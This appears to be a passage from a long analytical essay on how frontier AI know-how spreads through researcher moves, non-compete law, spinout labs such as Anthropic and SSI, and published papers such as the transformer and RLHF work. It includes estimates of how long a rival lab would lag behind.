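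Recruits also know which of their old colleagues are good. Keenable's *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025*, an automated scan of news reports, found 20 named moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Eight were from OpenAI to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. Recruits bringing in former colleagues could explain that cluster, but Meta was also making many offers at once. The scan counts only moves that reporters covered by name, so the real total is higher.

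### What the law lets people take

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal statute, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't cover a person's general skill, so an engineer who changes jobs may use the skill she has gained in designing and debugging training runs, but she may not take the code or disclose a secret recipe. Much of what researchers know is harder to classify. For example, knowing that an approach tends to be unstable seems like general experience, but knowing the exact settings that fixed the instability seems like a secret.

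Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI amended its complaint, and on 15 June she dismissed it again without allowing another amendment. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

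Litigator Sarah Tishler, in comments on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's site, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. Receipt and use are hard to prove because a rival's training code is normally as secret as the plaintiff's. An individual who takes files faces more legal risk than the company that hires him, and xAI has also sued a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI.

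The other legal tool is the non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, has long refused to enforce such clauses, and since 2024 it has treated them as void even if the employee signed them in another state. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. States therefore still set their own rules.

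British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable in length and scope. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was paying some departing staff not to work for competitors for up to a year. A 2023 government proposal to cap non-competes at three months had not become law by the end of 2025. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, so a researcher may find it easier to move from a Californian lab to one in Beijing than between two labs in Beijing.

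The growth rates given earlier, threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency and fifteenfold for effective compute, allow a rough estimate of what a paid year off is worth to the old employer. A rival with the leader's compute and methods that are m months old then has this lag:

lag = m × log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41 × m

For methods a year old, this gives the five-month lag calculated earlier. Six months away sets the rival back two and a half months, and a three-month cap would reduce that to just over one. This estimate assumes that the rival has no other source of new methods. It also leaves out the recruit's judgement, which will go out of date more slowly than the techniques she knows.

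### Evidence that knowledge follows people

Economists have mostly studied this question through patents, because citations to earlier patents leave a trail. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) looked at how often a company cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring the inventor, and compared the change with citations to similar patents whose inventors the company had not hired. This comparison guards against mistaking a trend for an effect of hiring, since companies may hire people whose work they were already using more and more.

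On average, hiring raised the company's use of the recruit's earlier inventions, measured by citations, by about 219 percent. The recruit's own later patents accounted for almost half of the increase, and that share stayed high for years. Colleagues evidently learn from a recruit, but a large part of the benefit depends on the recruit staying. Two of the researchers Meta hired from OpenAI in 2025 went back within a month, according to Wired.

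Michigan banned non-compete clauses until 1985, when it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Movement between employers in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states, and by more among inventors with narrow specialities. The accident makes the study persuasive, because employers had not lobbied for the change in expectation of needing it. The fall is small, however, which suggests that non-competes delay determined recruiters more than they stop them.

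In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied every change that US states made to the enforcement of non-competes between 1991 and 2014. A typical increase in enforcement led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the next ten years. Stricter enforcement keeps researchers in place, so the drop suggests that those who move take something useful with them.

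None of these studies covers AI laboratories, which patent little of what matters to them and work on a timescale of months. Patent citations also miss knowledge passed on in conversation, so they probably understate what a recruit brings. The studies are good evidence that knowledge moves with people, but they are little help in estimating how fast a rival could catch up by hiring.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

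Meta is the best available example of a lab trying to catch up by hiring. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, the latest of its open-weight models, to a lukewarm reception. Some critics accused the company of training on test questions, which an AI executive then at Meta denied (Fortune, July 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unhappy with Llama's direction and that month called Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, for advice.

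Two days later Wang sent a memo. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), it mainly recommended relying on a small, exceptionally strong team and being willing to start from scratch. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and made Wang head of what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. The $14.3 billion was not Wang's pay. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026) points out that Wang had never led the training of a frontier model. Zuckerberg wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

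On 27 June Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025). A few days later Zuckerberg named the recruits to Meta's superintelligence group. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, which makes AI hardware.

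By 19 July the group had 44 members, if a list posted on X is genuine. The poster said it came from an anonymous Meta employee. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reported that 40 percent of the members on the list (about 18 people) had come from OpenAI, 20 percent (about 9) from DeepMind and 15 percent (about 7) from Scale. OpenAI was also the largest source of the recruits Zuckerberg named, with DeepMind second, which weakly supports the list.

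Reports of pay are less reliable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). He was trying to keep those staff and had reason to portray his rival as desperate. Wccftech reports that one recruit from OpenAI denied receiving such a bonus, but also reports a $200 million signing bonus for Apple's head of foundation models. The person who posted the list guessed that each member earned $10 million to $100 million a year, which would total $0.4 billion to $4.4 billion a year for the whole group.

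### What Meta got

Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after the main hiring. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Part of the gain comes from Muse Spark reasoning step by step before it answers, which Maverick does not do. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), a Meta executive said the model was not a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding.

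Artificial Analysis revises its index often, and scores from different versions can't be compared. For example, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in its strongest setting in September and 37 on the version in use in late November. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives the scores below, all from the September version. The last two columns show the highest-ranked model at the time of each Meta release.

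| Meta's release, 2026 | Score | Best model at the time | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 53 | Claude Fable 5 | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 57 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |

A stronger setting of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. The April model has no score on this version of the test, but it scored eight points below Muse Spark 1.1 on the version used in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

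Meta's gap to the best model fell from nine points in July to five in September. In July Muse Spark 1.1 only tied with GPT-5.4, which was already on the market in April, so Meta was at least three months behind. In September the partners' setting matched Claude Fable 5, the leader in early July, which suggests a lag of at least two months. Meta was a frontier actor under the six-month cut-off in both months.

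Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Its strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on a newer version of the index, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Semafor reported that Altman had told his staff in the summer of 2025 that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Fifteen months later, Meta was slightly ahead of OpenAI by this measure, although GPT-6 Astra still beat Meta's model on some programming tests. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, warns that companies can game benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, which partly addresses that concern.

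### Whether a few people can carry a laboratory's know-how

Sceptics object that a frontier lab's ability lies in a large team and its infrastructure, so it stays behind when a few people leave. Research on another profession supports them. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that the performance of star stock analysts who changed banks fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved alone or joined a weaker firm, while those who joined a stronger firm had no significant drop.

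Meta's recruits mostly escaped those conditions. They came in groups, with perhaps 18 from OpenAI alone, so former colleagues could work together again. They also joined a company with enormous resources. Exame, citing Fortune's reporting, puts the core model team at under 200 people and nearer 100, but that team depends on far larger groups of engineers, infrastructure specialists and product developers elsewhere in Meta. A small team knew enough to rebuild a model programme in nine months, but only with a large organisation already in place around it.

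Meta also had a great deal of money, and it expects to make capital investments of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Even the highest estimate of the group's pay is only about 3 percent of the 2026 figure, although not all of Meta's investment goes to training models. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Zuckerberg said on the Cheeky Pint podcast (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that the company had committed $100 billion or more before he had seen the new models. In The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026), he attributed the result both to computing and investment and to the team's long scientific work. He has an interest in defending the spending on both, so his account doesn't help to separate their contributions.

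A better clue is Meta's claim, reported by Fortune (2026) at the April launch, that its rebuilt methods reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". The new model came out a year after Maverick. Efficiency across the field improves threefold a year on average, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about two years (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). Meta therefore seems to have caught up by about a year in methods, which more chips alone would not have achieved.

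That is probably the strongest sign that the recruits mattered, but Meta made the measurement itself, on capabilities it chose, and compared the result with a model that had disappointed. Anyone who read the published work on reasoning models after DeepSeek's R1 could have achieved some of the gain. Meta's existing researchers may also have found some of it.

Results at other laboratories suggest that hiring on this scale isn't necessary. Musk's company had lost at least eight people to OpenAI, but its Grok 4.6 still tied with Muse Spark 1.3 at 61 in September. OpenAI had lost more people to Meta than any other laboratory had, and its GPT-5.4 was still ahead of Muse Spark in April. A departing researcher leaves most of what she knows with her old team, so the rival gains much more than the former employer loses. The number of frontier actors can therefore rise without any existing ones dropping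 out.

The objection applies best to a poorer rival. A company with few chips and no experienced engineers could hire the same 44 people and would still lack most of what Meta gave them to work with.

### Movement between the United States and China

Many of the top AI researchers of Chinese origin work outside China. The most detailed count is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) by MacroPolo, a US think tank on China. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, and defines country of origin as where a person earned their first degree. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, the share of Chinese origin rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent.

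More Chinese researchers were therefore starting their careers at home or going back. The count doesn't show how many did each, and it is a poor measure of experience with frontier training, because companies' most valuable staff often stop publishing. Many Chinese researchers also still move abroad. Half of the 44 people on the leaked Meta list were from China, according to the person who posted it.

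Some senior researchers have moved back to China. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, rising to vice-president of research at DeepMind, before joining ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models. Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent in December 2025. Researchers like these know which research directions a leading American lab chose and which it abandoned, and neither weight security nor a block on distillation would stop them from using that knowledge.

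The importance of these hires is easy to exaggerate. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any American affiliation. CAISI later rated a DeepSeek model the most capable Chinese one it had tested, so a laboratory can come close to the frontier with mostly home-trained staff. Toner told the Senate committee that Chinese scientists and engineers are genuinely innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that China's advances rest solely on theft. ByteDance had employed Wu for well over a year when Zhang Yiming conceded in July 2026 that the company was falling behind without distillation.

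## New labs founded by departing researchers

A researcher who changes employers strengthens an existing company, but several who leave together and start their own company, called a spinout lab, can create a new frontier actor. Investors often call recent spinout labs neolabs, a looser term that also covers young AI research companies whose founders never worked at a frontier laboratory.

### How a spinout forms

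A spinout usually begins with a group, because no single person knows how to do everything needed to train a large model. One person may know how to choose the data, another how to keep thousands of chips working together, and a third how to run the reinforcement learning. Former colleagues already know what each of them can do, and they can rebuild the systems they were used to, whereas a lone recruit has to fit what she knows into her new employer's systems.

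Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Three colleagues joined him: Sanjay Ghemawat, who helped build Google's computing infrastructure; Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain; and Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini models. According to Inc. Russia, Discovery Loop built its own distributed file system, version-control system and job scheduler within months. Dean and Ghemawat had worked on Google's infrastructure for more than two decades, so they knew what they needed. But AI agents have also run more than 5,000 improvement cycles on Discovery Loop's models and infrastructure, so some of the speed may come from the agents.

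Next the group needs money, and because it has no product, investors back it on the founders' record. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports that Discovery Loop's backers include Alphabet, Google's parent company, which now owns part of what its former staff create. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the OpenAI researcher was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name yet.

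The group also needs chips, and the companies that sell or rent them are often investors too. Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Much of the money will probably return to Nvidia as chip orders, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Nvidia also won a customer from Google, whose chips SSI had mainly used, according to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026).

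### The main cases

In the table below, a lab's model counts as near the frontier if it trailed the best public model by six months or less.

| Lab | Founders' former employers | Founded | Money raised | First model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Early 2021 | $126.8 billion before its stock-market listing, $107 billion with it | Claude, March 2023 |
| Inflection AI | DeepMind, Google, LinkedIn | March 2022 | $1.5 billion | None |
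| xAI | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Tesla | March 2023 | About $42 billion, partly debt | Grok-2, August 2024 |
| Mistral AI | DeepMind, Meta | April 2023 | About $3 billion by September 2025 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 (borderline) |
| Reflection AI | DeepMind | March 2024 | About $2.1 billion by October 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Mainly OpenAI | June 2024 | $8 billion | None released |
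| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | February 2025 | At least $2 billion | None |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Around the end of 2025 | About $1 billion | None |
| Discovery Loop | Google | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | None |

The $126.8 billion is the estimate in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). The AMI Labs figure comes from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, and the SSI total comes from an *Economist* report that Singh summarises in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Globes puts SSI's total at $7 billion, but SSI's known rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion add up to $8 billion. For xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Reflection, the table adds up the rounds that the companies announced or the press reported.

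The last column relies partly on the companies' own test results. xAI reported that Grok-2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then three months old. Mistral claimed that Mistral Large 2 matched GPT-4o at writing code. It was weaker on general knowledge and mathematics, however, and closer overall to the best model of late 2023.

### Anthropic's path to the frontier

In 2020 OpenAI published papers on its GPT-3 model and on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Anthropic's seven founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research; Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling study. Between them, they knew how to train one of the largest language models of the time and could predict how much better a larger one would be, so they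 did not need GPT-3's weights to build their own models.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, before it had anything to sell. By the summer of 2022 it had trained a first version of Claude but held it back, partly out of concern that a release would speed up competition. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, 26 months after the company started. Claude was roughly as good as the model used in the original ChatGPT but weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same day. A year later, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic reported.

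Cloud companies paid for much of Anthropic's next stage. By early 2023 Google had bought about 10 percent of the company for a reported $300 million, which brought Anthropic's total funding to about $1 billion at Claude's launch. In autumn 2023 Amazon and Google together promised up to $6 billion more, and Anthropic trained and ran its models on their clouds.

Customers' payments then became large enough to support further borrowing and chip orders. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists commitments of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion to SpaceX by May 2029, as well as an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. SpaceX owns xAI and Google makes Gemini, so two of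 Anthropic's suppliers evidently value its business enough to supply a competitor.

In November Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81 billion, plus $26 billion in a private placement led by its hardware and data-centre suppliers. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 in producing the most capable models. At the time of the listing, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

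### Thinking Machines and a later start

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her early team included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led much of its work on reinforcement learning. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, all of which initially came from other developers.

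The company then lost some of its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A young lab's know-how is concentrated in a few people, so a richer company can take much of it back by hiring them.

In July 2026, after 17 months, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that the lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes as trained from scratch. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the lab conceded it was not the best model available and offered it as one that businesses could adapt. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, according to the Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The best model had scored 58 in October, and Meta's September model scored 37 even on the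 harsher version of the index in use by late November. Inkling 2 Small is therefore probably more than six months behind the best models, although its name suggests that a larger version will follow.

Thinking Machines had twice as much money in July 2025 as Anthropic had when Claude launched in March 2023, but frontier models had become much more expensive. If the computing power used for frontier models grows fivefold a year, it grew about 43-fold in those 28 months (5^2.33 ≈ 43). Cheaper chips and better methods offset only part of that growth.

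### How many reached the frontier

Of the nine labs in the table, Anthropic and xAI clearly reached the frontier, and Mistral arguably did. Excluding AMI Labs and Discovery Loop, which are too young to judge, that is two or three of seven, or 29 to 43 percent. Mistral took 15 months to reach it, xAI 17 and Anthropic 26. By the end of 2025, Mistral's models were well behind the leaders'.

The founders' records don't explain why only three of the seven labs have succeeded. Sutskever, whose lab is not one of the three, helped create the GPT models and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current wave of AI, so he is at least as distinguished as anyone at the labs that succeeded. The date of founding fits better, since those three labs had all started by April 2023. But seven labs are too few to separate the effect of the date from that of money, and the later labs have had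 less time.

Inflection's history suggests that a lab needs continuing income as well as a large first investment. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, started it with the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. By mid-2023 it had raised $1.5 billion, more than twice what Anthropic had at the same age, and was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In March 2024 it claimed its newest model reached more than 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 percent of the training compute. GPT-4 was a year old by then, so Inflection was still outside the six-month limit. Its chatbot, Pi, earned little. Less than two weeks after the announcement, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

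xAI had fewer worries about income, because Musk could raise $6 billion in May 2024 for a company with few paying customers. Most of its 11 other founders had left by early 2026, but its models remained competitive that autumn. Once a lab has a large staff, working infrastructure and a steady supply of chips, it can evidently outlast its founders' departure.

SSI is the hardest case to judge because it plans to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities, without releasing intermediate products. An investor said in August 2026 that its first model was days away, but SSI had not publicly released one by late November, 29 months after its founding. That is longer than any of the successful labs took, but SSI may have strong unreleased models.

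### Why the success rate is probably lower

The table lists well-known labs, and labs usually become well known by succeeding or raising a lot of money. A group that left OpenAI, failed to find investors and took jobs elsewhere wouldn't appear in it. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* rightly calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, but these two examples don't show how often that happens. Radical also co-led Discovery Loop's funding round, so it benefits when investors are optimistic.

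Wider counts vary with the definition. *The Economist* found 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Radical counts more than 40 over three years, with $40 billion. *The OpenAI mafia*, a TechCrunch list, covers 18 startups by former OpenAI staff alone. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026), an automated census of public data up to September, covers founders from several labs. Its funding total of about $74 billion is below PitchBook's figure for Anthropic alone, so it must leave out a lot of money, but its company count is still useful.

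Two or three of the 51 succeeded, which is 4 to 6 percent. This probably understates the chances of a lab trying to reach the frontier, because many of the 51 are doing something else, such as developing drugs. The table's 29 to 43 percent overstates those chances, because a lab had to be famous to be included. If 14 or 15 new labs start each year, as in *The Economist*'s count, and 4 to 6 percent reach the frontier, this route adds a frontier actor every 14 to 21 months. But no lab in the table that started after April 2023 has shown a frontier model, so the current rate may be lower.

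### Whether safety-minded founders add to the race

Anthropic's founders left because they thought OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Sutskever had also clashed with Altman over safety and commercial pressure, and was among the board members who briefly removed him as chief executive in November 2023. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* describes SSI's purpose as building superintelligence without interference from commercial interests.

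Critics argue that such departures make the danger worse. Since the old lab keeps most of its know-how, there are two labs instead of one. To influence the industry or study the most advanced systems, the new lab has to stay near the frontier. It then competes for customers and chips, and every lab has less time to make its models safe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has argued that competition makes it harder for developers to put safety first.

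The history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within about two years of losing Anthropic's founders, so their departure added a frontier actor without removing one. Keenable's census also includes companies founded by former Anthropic staff. The evidence on speed is less clear. Anthropic delayed Claude in 2022, but OpenAI started the public race anyway. By 2026, Anthropic was releasing some of the strongest models, so it was helping to set the pace.

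Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others, and that such developers can set an example. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced them, although governments were pressing all the companies for such commitments at the time.

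The disagreement therefore depends on what would have happened without the new lab. In 2021 only a few organisations were at the frontier, so Anthropic's arrival changed the competition a great deal and could also have had a large influence on the other labs. Another safety-minded lab today would change the competition less and have less influence, which weakens both the case against SSI and the case for it.

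Critics also doubt that a lab's founding purpose survives its growth. In the week of Anthropic's listing, an open letter called for the rejection of the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*). Amodei replied after the listing that the company would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He has since published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out what he wants from AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own (summarised by Zvi in *AI #197*).

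The pledge will be expensive to keep. Anthropic plans to spend $900 billion on computing by 2045, and InterCapital describes its finances as a race between usage-based revenue and a compute bill fixed by contract. A long pause would cut the revenue but not the bill. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, which weakens the charge that they are motivated by money but doesn't change what the company owes its suppliers.

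### What weight security does to this route

Weight security does nothing directly to stop a spinout. The founders leave with what they remember, and they train their own model.

Strict compartments inside a lab, which limit each person to part of its methods, could leave a departing group with less. Suppose that a frontier model takes k areas of know-how, that n people leave together, and that each person knows any given area with probability p. The chance that the group covers every area is:

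chance = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^k

If each of seven founders knows half of the six areas on average, the chance that together they cover all six is about 95 percent. If compartments reduce that average to one area in six, the chance falls to 14 percent.

Founders choose one another, so they do better than a randomly chosen group would. Seven specialists can cover six areas if one of them knows whom to ask. Senior managers who oversee several compartments are best placed to know, and Amodei, Sutskever, Murati and Dean all held such jobs before they left. Compartments would probably do more to stop a group of junior engineers, but such a group would also find it much harder to raise a billion dollars.

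## Published papers and technical reports

Published papers spread a laboratory's methods more widely than a spinout does, because anyone can read them freely and legally. Weight security does nothing to limit who reads them. But few readers can turn a paper into a strong model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, and the same is true of a published one.

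### From a paper to a working model

A rival's engineers first have to understand the method well enough to write it as code, and summaries can mislead them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes DeepSeek as training R1 in two stages, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples and then RL. DeepSeek actually used two more stages, fine-tuning the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and then running a second round of RL. A rival that stopped after the first two stages would probably get a model that is good at mathematics but writes poorly.

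Engineers working from a published paper have to supply whatever it omits. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, surveyed attempts to reproduce the model and noted that DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor its full settings. A later revision of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives many of the settings. It also gives the number of RL questions, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, but not the questions themselves.

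One wrong setting can make a good method look much worse than it is. DeepSeek compared its RL method, GRPO, with an older standard method, PPO, which has a parameter, λ, that controls how strongly the reward for a final answer affects earlier steps. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0 it did nearly as well. This is probably because the signal shrinks by a factor of λ with each token. At 0.95, only about 0.00004 of it remains after 200 tokens, so almost none reaches the start of a long reasoning trace.

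Papers and reports also commonly omit failed attempts. DeepSeek was unusually open about its own, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's first report recorded two. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and the other used a search method borrowed from game-playing programs.

The next step is to test on a small model. DeepSeek tested its own recipe at 30 billion parameters, on older chips, before using it on the full-sized model. But Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested published techniques on small language models and found that some techniques known to help large models made the small ones worse, so a rival relying on such a test would wrongly discard them. Other techniques need many chips even for a test. One example, from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is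 better ways to split a training job across chips, which take few calculations in total but a lot of hardware at once.

The last step, the full-sized run, depends on infrastructure that a paper can describe but not provide. DeepSeek's RL software has separate parts for generating attempts, scoring them with other models, checking answers by rule, and updating the model. When most of these parts finish, the software clears them from the chips' memory to make room for the next. DeepSeek ran this system on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version of the model that learned by RL alone. Attempts to reproduce the work are most likely to fail here, because few readers have the hardware to find out what goes wrong.

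### The transformer

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), read text one token at a time. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the paper's translation results that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than earlier systems of similar quality.

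The results in "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, were easy to reproduce. Google's researchers had trained their base model in 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and they released their code. OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model, published in June 2018, and Google followed with BERT that October. By 2020 OpenAI had scaled the design to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

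"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was about translation and gave readers little reason to expect that a vastly larger transformer would write essays and code. OpenAI discovered that it could by paying to train larger and larger models. A rival that read the paper in 2017 could still have been years behind in 2020 for lack of money or conviction.

### Learning from human preferences

Also in June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system towards goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A separate reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL then trained the robot to earn high predicted rewards. If the reward model gives clips A and B the scores r_A and r_B, its prediction is:

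chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of two points means that a person should choose A about 88 percent of the time.

OpenAI applied training on human feedback to language models in 2019 and to writing summaries in 2020. In March 2022 it published the InstructGPT paper, in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the full-sized version on human feedback took less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, that November.

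Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this method to illustrate what a thief could gain from an unpublished idea. They argue that anyone who had the method early could have made every later language model they trained much more useful. The core idea was public for almost five years before InstructGPT, but for most of that time nobody had a language model good enough to make the human feedback worthwhile, so the advantage would probably have been small at first.

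Rivals that used the published method still had to find their own prompts and people to write and rank answers, which was expensive. OpenAI had used prompts that its customers submitted and hired about 40 people for this work. Meta reported in its July 2023 Llama 2 paper that it had collected more than a million human comparisons.

Researchers took some of the knowledge with them to new companies. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with four others, went on to co-found Anthropic, which published its own version of the method for language models in April 2022, a month after InstructGPT. Anthropic's speed is therefore weak evidence of how fast a team that had only read the papers could have moved.

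### The R1 recipe and its copies

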